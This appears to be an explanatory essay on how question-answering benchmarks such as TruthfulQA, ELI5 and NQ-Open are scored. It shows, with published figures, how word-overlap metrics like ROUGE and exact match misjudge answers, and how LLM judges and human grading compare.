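Suppose three true answers have probabilities of 0.004, 0.003 and 0.002 and two false ones have 0.006 and 0.001. MC1 is zero because a false answer is the most probable. MC2 is 0.009/0.016, or 0.56. If the question writer adds another wording of a false answer, with a probability of 0.004, MC2 falls to 0.45 although the model hasn't changed. Both scores also use raw likelihoods, so they favour short answers and common wordings, as in CommonsenseQA.

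### Where the versions agree and disagree

In both versions, larger models usually did worse than smaller ones of the same family. The GPT-Neo/J model with 6 billion parameters had a share of true answers 17 points lower than the one with 125 million, and scored 12 points lower in the probability version. Lin and colleagues attribute this to larger models learning their training text better, including its misconceptions. They take the trend's appearance in both versions as a sign that it did not come from the human grading.

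The versions disagree about how good the models are compared with one another. In the written version, UnifiedQA, a family of models that researchers had trained specifically to answer questions, was far ahead of GPT-3 with its default prompt. In the probability version no model did significantly better than guessing, and most did worse. These are the human judgements of the written answers, in percent:

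| Model | True | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA, 60 million parameters | 58.0 | 49.2 | 8.0 |
| UnifiedQA, 2.8 billion | 54.0 | 64.5 | 19.1 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 29.3 | 89.8 | 20.8 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 20.4 | 97.6 | 18.2 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion, prompt asking for care | 58.1 | 63.3 | 21.4 |
| A person with internet access | 94 | – | 87 |

UnifiedQA's lead comes mostly from answers that avoid the question. When answers must be informative as well as true, four of the five models score within about three points of one another, and the smallest UnifiedQA is far behind. A probability score can't reward an evasive answer unless the list includes one, which is probably why UnifiedQA's lead disappears under that scoring. So here the probability version was closer than the headline truthfulness score to what a user would care about. The prompt that asked for care likewise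 raised truthfulness by 38 points, but it raised the share of true and informative answers by only three.

Newer models, including InstructGPT and a GPT-3 model that could search the web, improved significantly on the written version. On the probability version, the largest of the newer models finally did better than smaller ones, but scores rose very slowly with size. By linear extrapolation, an InstructGPT model with $10^{20}$ parameters would score only 48%, although Lin and colleagues expected faster progress in practice.

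The benchmark's creators later replaced the long option lists with two options per question. In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, they explain that many reference answers were paraphrases of one another, and ask whether models had been finding the true answer by looking for the odd one out. On the two-option version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human performance. The options still contain clues, since a small model learned to get 83% of the questions right from the options alone.

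### Scoring TruthfulQA's written answers automatically

Human grading is slow, so Lin and colleagues tested cheaper substitutes. For each answer $a$, the program finds the most similar true reference and the most similar false one, and subtracts:

$$d(a) = \max_{t \in T} \mathrm{sim}(a, t) - \max_{f \in F} \mathrm{sim}(a, f)$$

TruthfulQA counts an answer as true if it is more similar to the closest true reference answer than to the closest false one. Similarity can be measured with ROUGE-1, BLEU or BLEURT, a neural network that scores how close two texts are in meaning, though the paper reports no results for BLEU. The paper also uses GPT-judge, a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters, fine-tuned to judge answers on about 22,000 examples labelled true or false.

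The subtraction helps because words that appear in every answer to a question cancel out. But suppose a question about whether coughing can stop a heart attack had one true reference, 'No, "cough CPR" is ineffective for heart attacks', and one false reference, "Coughing can help stop a heart attack". The correct answer "Coughing cannot stop a heart attack" has a ROUGE-1 of 0.14 with the true reference and 0.77 with the false one, so it counts as false. TruthfulQA includes several wordings of each reference to reduce this problem, but it can't include every possible wording.

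The table gives the percentage of answers on which each method agreed with the human verdict. The first column of figures shows the agreement achieved by calling every answer false.

| Who answered | All false | ROUGE-1 | BLEURT | GPT-judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B, prompt asking for care | 41.9 | 91.9 | 94.1 | 95.1 |
| GPT-3 175B | 79.6 | 89.0 | 90.8 | 96.2 |
| GPT-3 175B, prompt full of conspiracy theories | 87.5 | 84.8 | 82.3 | 93.6 |
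| GPT-3 350M | 63.2 | 65.7 | 64.3 | 90.2 |
| UnifiedQA 60M | 42.0 | 54.8 | 58.0 | 86.8 |
| A person | 6.0 | 71.7 | 72.1 | 89.5 |

ROUGE-1 does well on GPT-3's careful answers, probably because many of them are the stock phrase "I have no comment". On the conspiratorial answers, it is less accurate than labeling every answer false. It misjudges 28.3% of the person's answers. Only 6% of those answers were false, so at least 22% of them were true answers that ROUGE-1 marked false. The person, who was truthful 94% of the time, would therefore get a ROUGE-1 score between 66% and 78%.

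GPT-judge is much better, but Lin and colleagues always trained it on all 817 questions, so it is useful only for this benchmark. To test it on one family of models, they trained it on the other families' answers. It ranked the models within each family in the same order as people did, but it was less reliable between families. People rated the smallest UnifiedQA and the careful GPT-3 as equally truthful, at 58%, while GPT-judge gave them 63% and 57%. It also did poorly on long answers. One answer gave the Loch Ness Monster as the largest animal in the lake, then said this was a joke and correctly named the Atlantic salmon, but GPT-judge marked it false.

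### Long answers to Reddit questions

TruthfulQA's answers are single sentences, while those in ELI5, a dataset from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, are paragraphs. The KILT benchmark ranked systems on ELI5 by ROUGE-L, taking the highest score against any of the roughly 12 human answers to each question. In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) built a system that led this ranking, then investigated whether its lead reflected better answers.

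| Answer | ROUGE-L, test set | ROUGE-L, validation set |
|---|---|---|
| Krishna and colleagues' system | 23.2 | 24.4 |
| BART + DPR, an earlier system | 17.4 | 18.5 |
| The question, copied five times | 16.9 | 20.0 |
| A random answer to another question | 15.5 | 16.2 |
| RAG, an earlier system | 14.1 | 16.1 |
| The longest human answer | – | 21.2 |

(KILT hides the human answers to the test questions, so the last row has only one figure.)

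Krishna and colleagues found that copying the question earned a higher ROUGE score than a real system did, and that their new system outscored a human answer by 3.2 points. Yet volunteers preferred the human answer in 68% of 203 ratings and the new system's in 14%. The system was supposed to use Wikipedia passages it had looked up, but replacing these with random passages lowered its score only from 24.4 to 24.2, and volunteers barely noticed a difference.

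The comparison is slightly unfair to the human answer, which can match only the other human answers, while the system's answer can match all of them. Reddit users can also read earlier answers and may try not to repeat them, which would lower the overlap further. Most of the volunteers were computer science students who often didn't know the topic, so they could judge relevance more easily than accuracy. A copied question would still be a bad answer after any plausible correction for these problems.

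Length explains part of the result. The system wrote 187 words on average, and cutting its answers short lowered their ROUGE-L. This seems to contradict the Canberra example, where extra words lower the score, but the formula accounts for both. Adding one word that has a probability $m$ of matching raises the expected ROUGE-1 if

$$m > \frac{F_1}{2}$$

When an answer's ROUGE score is 0.2, adding a word raises the expected score if the word has more than a 10% chance of matching the reference. If the reference is a long paragraph, common words like "the" and "because" easily pass that threshold. If the reference is just "Canberra" and the answer already contains it, every additional word lowers the score.

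### Short answers graded by people

Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches with short reference answers, should suit word matching better. Kamalloo and colleagues took 301 questions from its open version, NQ-Open, and collected 1,490 different answers from 12 systems. Two of the researchers judged each answer without knowing which system it came from and with a search engine to check facts, and a third settled the 202 disagreements. The table shows accuracy in percent for six systems:

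| System | Exact match | Token F1 | InstructGPT as judge | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no examples | 12.6 | 27.5 | 77.1 | 71.4 |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples | 33.9 | 50.5 | 67.8 | 75.8 |
| DPR | 45.9 | 52.3 | 55.1 | 58.8 |
| FiD-KD | 50.8 | 61.2 | 70.4 | 73.1 |
| R2-D2 | 52.8 | 61.4 | 68.4 | 71.4 |
| EMDR² | 53.2 | 62.6 | 68.4 | 73.1 |

InstructGPT without examples had the lowest exact-match score of the 12 systems, but human graders found it as accurate as R2-D2, which was second best by exact match. With examples, InstructGPT ranked first in the human grading, almost three points ahead of FiD-KD and EMDR², but ten of the other 11 systems scored higher on exact match. The examples raised its exact-match score by 21 points but its human-graded accuracy by only about four, so it evidently learned from them mostly to answer briefly.

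Kamalloo and colleagues used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones, to measure how well each method's ranking matched the human one. Exact match got 0.23, token F1 0.37 and the InstructGPT judge 0.75. But the low figure for exact match comes mostly from the two InstructGPT entries. For the ten other systems, which were trained to give short answers, the published scores give a tau of about 0.65. Word matching therefore ranks systems tolerably well if they answer in the same style, but very poorly if they don't.

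People accepted 493 answers that exact match had rejected. About half expressed the same meaning as the reference in different words, such as "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" for "B. R. Ambedkar". Another 21% answered questions with many possible answers, 15% were more or less specific than the reference ("1960" for "July 4, 1960"), and 14% were rejected because the question was ambiguous or the reference was wrong.

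The language-model judges had a different weakness, which was that they accepted some wrong answers. People marked 86 of InstructGPT's answers wrong when it was prompted without examples. The InstructGPT judge accepted at least 30 of these, typically long answers with unsupported details, and GPT-4 accepted nine of the same kind.

Results were similar on *EVOUNA*, a larger set of answers from *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) that Feng and colleagues later rechecked. All five systems ranked differently under word matching than under human grading on its Natural Questions part, but none did on its TriviaQA part, perhaps because TriviaQA lists many accepted wordings for each answer.

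### Hallucination detectors that measured length

A hallucination is a fluent but false statement by a model. A hallucination detector scores each answer without using a reference, and false answers should score higher. Testing a detector requires knowing which answers are false, and many researchers decided this using ROUGE-L with the 0.3 threshold. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) repeated such tests with GPT-4o mini as the judge of correctness, using answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD.

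The researchers first compared ROUGE and the judge with human verdicts on 200 of Mistral's answers, deliberately including many on which the two methods disagreed. The published rates are consistent with 70 of these answers being hallucinations, of which each method caught 67. ROUGE also flagged 100 correct answers, while the judge flagged 24. Because of how the sample was chosen, these error rates don't apply to ordinary answers, but they do show that ROUGE errs mostly by rejecting correct answers.

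The study measures detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random false answer a higher score than a random correct one. Guessing gets 0.5. These are the results for Mistral on NQ-Open, without examples in the prompt:

| Detector | ROUGE decides what is false | GPT-4o mini decides |
|---|---|---|
| eRank (how spread out the model's internal activations are) | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore (how consistent the activations are across several answers) | 0.873 | 0.669 |
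| Perplexity of the answer | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy (how much several answers differ in meaning) | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length of the answer | 0.934 | 0.634 |

Semantic entropy is the worst of the four real detectors when ROUGE supplies the labels and the best when the judge does. Counting words beats all four with ROUGE's labels. ROUGE marks most long answers as false, so any detector that responds to length seems to find hallucinations. Length is still somewhat useful with the judge's labels because false answers do tend to be longer.

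The study's headline figure is a fall of up to 45.9%, for perplexity, which comes from dividing the drop from 0.852 to 0.584 by the lower number. Dividing by the higher number gives 31%. Measured from the 0.5 that guessing earns, perplexity lost about three quarters of its apparent skill, so the study's conclusion holds under each calculation. For Llama, however, perplexity and semantic entropy scored about the same under both methods when averaged over the three datasets.

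The choice of method also changes how accurate the two models seem. These are their scores on NQ-Open, in percent:

| Model and prompt | ROUGE-L of at least 0.3 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, no examples | 24.2 | 43.2 |
| Llama, five examples | 28.1 | 29.2 |
| Mistral, no examples | 7.8 | 39.0 |
| Mistral, five examples | 20.9 | 35.8 |

With five examples, Llama scores 7 points higher than Mistral under ROUGE but almost 7 points lower under the judge. The examples nearly closed the gap between the ROUGE and judge scores for Llama, but not for Mistral, which often ignored requests to be brief. They also increased the number of questions Llama refused from 139 to 692 out of 3,610, which explains much of the drop in its judge score.

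One way to describe the problem is that a marking method has two error rates. Its sensitivity $s$ is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its specificity $t$ is the share of wrong answers it rejects. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) estimates both for several methods, including ROUGE-L, from human labels on 300 questions. If a system's true accuracy is $p$, its measured accuracy is

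$$p\,s + (1-p)(1-t)$$

Suppose two systems are both right 70% of the time and ROUGE rejects 95% of wrong answers from either. If it accepts 90% of the correct answers from the system that writes briefly and 40% of those from the wordy one, they score 64.5% and 29.5%. Because ROUGE's error rate depends on style, it doesn't preserve the ranking of systems the way a constant error rate mostly would.

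### Where word counting still works

ROUGE is free, runs in moments on an ordinary computer, and gives the same score every time if the settings are the same. The software has many settings, such as whether to strip word endings or ignore common words, and researchers need to report which ones they used. Some published summarisation scores can't be compared because their settings weren't reported.

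ROUGE was the best of the simple metrics in *The Illusion of Progress*. With no examples in the prompt, it separated the answers that the judge accepted from those it rejected with an AUROC of 0.878 for Llama and 0.825 for Mistral across the three datasets. BERTScore, which compares embeddings of words, got 0.769 and 0.730, and BLEU did worse still. So ROUGE's raw scores contain a good deal of information about whether an answer is correct, and some of its errors come from applying one fixed threshold to answers of every length.

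ROUGE grades short answers in a fixed format almost as well as a language model does. *ListQA* (2026) asks models for lists of facts, and human graders marked 3,313 items from those lists. Counting an item as correct if its ROUGE-1 was at least 0.5 agreed with the graders 89.3% of the time, compared with 92.8% for a language-model judge. The difference is about 116 items, which may not matter for a quick check during development.

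ROUGE can also agree fairly well with human grades on some long texts. *BenGER* (2026) tests legal reasoning in German law, and ROUGE's correlation with human reviewers' average grade was 0.68 on 45 solutions. With so few solutions, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.8. Lawyers solve such cases in a set order with set terms, so good solutions probably share more wording than good answers on Reddit do.

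Exact match has a narrower use, as a lower bound on accuracy. In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026), a judge marked 171,228 answers and never rejected one that matched the reference exactly. It also accepted answers that didn't match exactly, and these made up 32% of the total. As the researchers gave models more documents to read, the answers got longer and exact match fell, though the answers were no less correct. Token recall, the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, closely tracked the judge's verdicts. It doesn't penalise length, so if the reference is "Canberra", the answer "Canberra is the capital of Australia" gets full marks, but so does the wrong answer "Sydney, not Canberra".

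Evaluators can also write the reference as a search pattern that covers several wordings. When Kamalloo and colleagues tried this on a set of questions from 2002, the patterns gave the same ranking of systems as human judges, except for the two InstructGPT entries. However, the patterns still underestimated accuracy by 9.9 points on average, and evaluators must write one for every question.

### What has replaced it, and at what cost

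Researchers now mostly use answer matching or a similar check by a language model, but some still report ROUGE as well. *EmbGen* (2026), for example, reports ROUGE and BLEU as coarse measures of overlap and uses a judge to decide whether answers are correct.

A judge can also separate wrong answers from refusals. Against the reference "Canberra", both "Sydney" and "I don't know" get a ROUGE of zero, though a user would much prefer the second. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) uses a judge with three labels: correct, incorrect and not attempted. The judge disagreed with a human annotator about whether the model had declined to answer in 16% of cases, and in ten of those 16 cases the judge marked a refusal and the annotator did not.

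Grading short answers with a small language model takes a modest amount of computation. If a grading prompt with instructions and examples takes 500 tokens, grading all 3,610 NQ-Open answers takes about 1.8 million tokens. A study that samples and grades ten answers per question needs ten times as many. Scores from a company's model may become impossible to reproduce if the company changes or withdraws it, whereas anyone can still compute ROUGE, which was introduced in 2004.

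The larger cost is paying people to mark the same answers as the judge, because its reliability varies with the task. In *Healthier LLMs* (2026), two people and a judge assessed 100 answers to public health questions. The judge agreed with the reviewers about as well as they agreed with each other on whether an answer was faithful to its source and complete. Its agreement with them on factual consistency was near zero, well below their agreement with each other, so the researchers dropped that criterion from further analysis.
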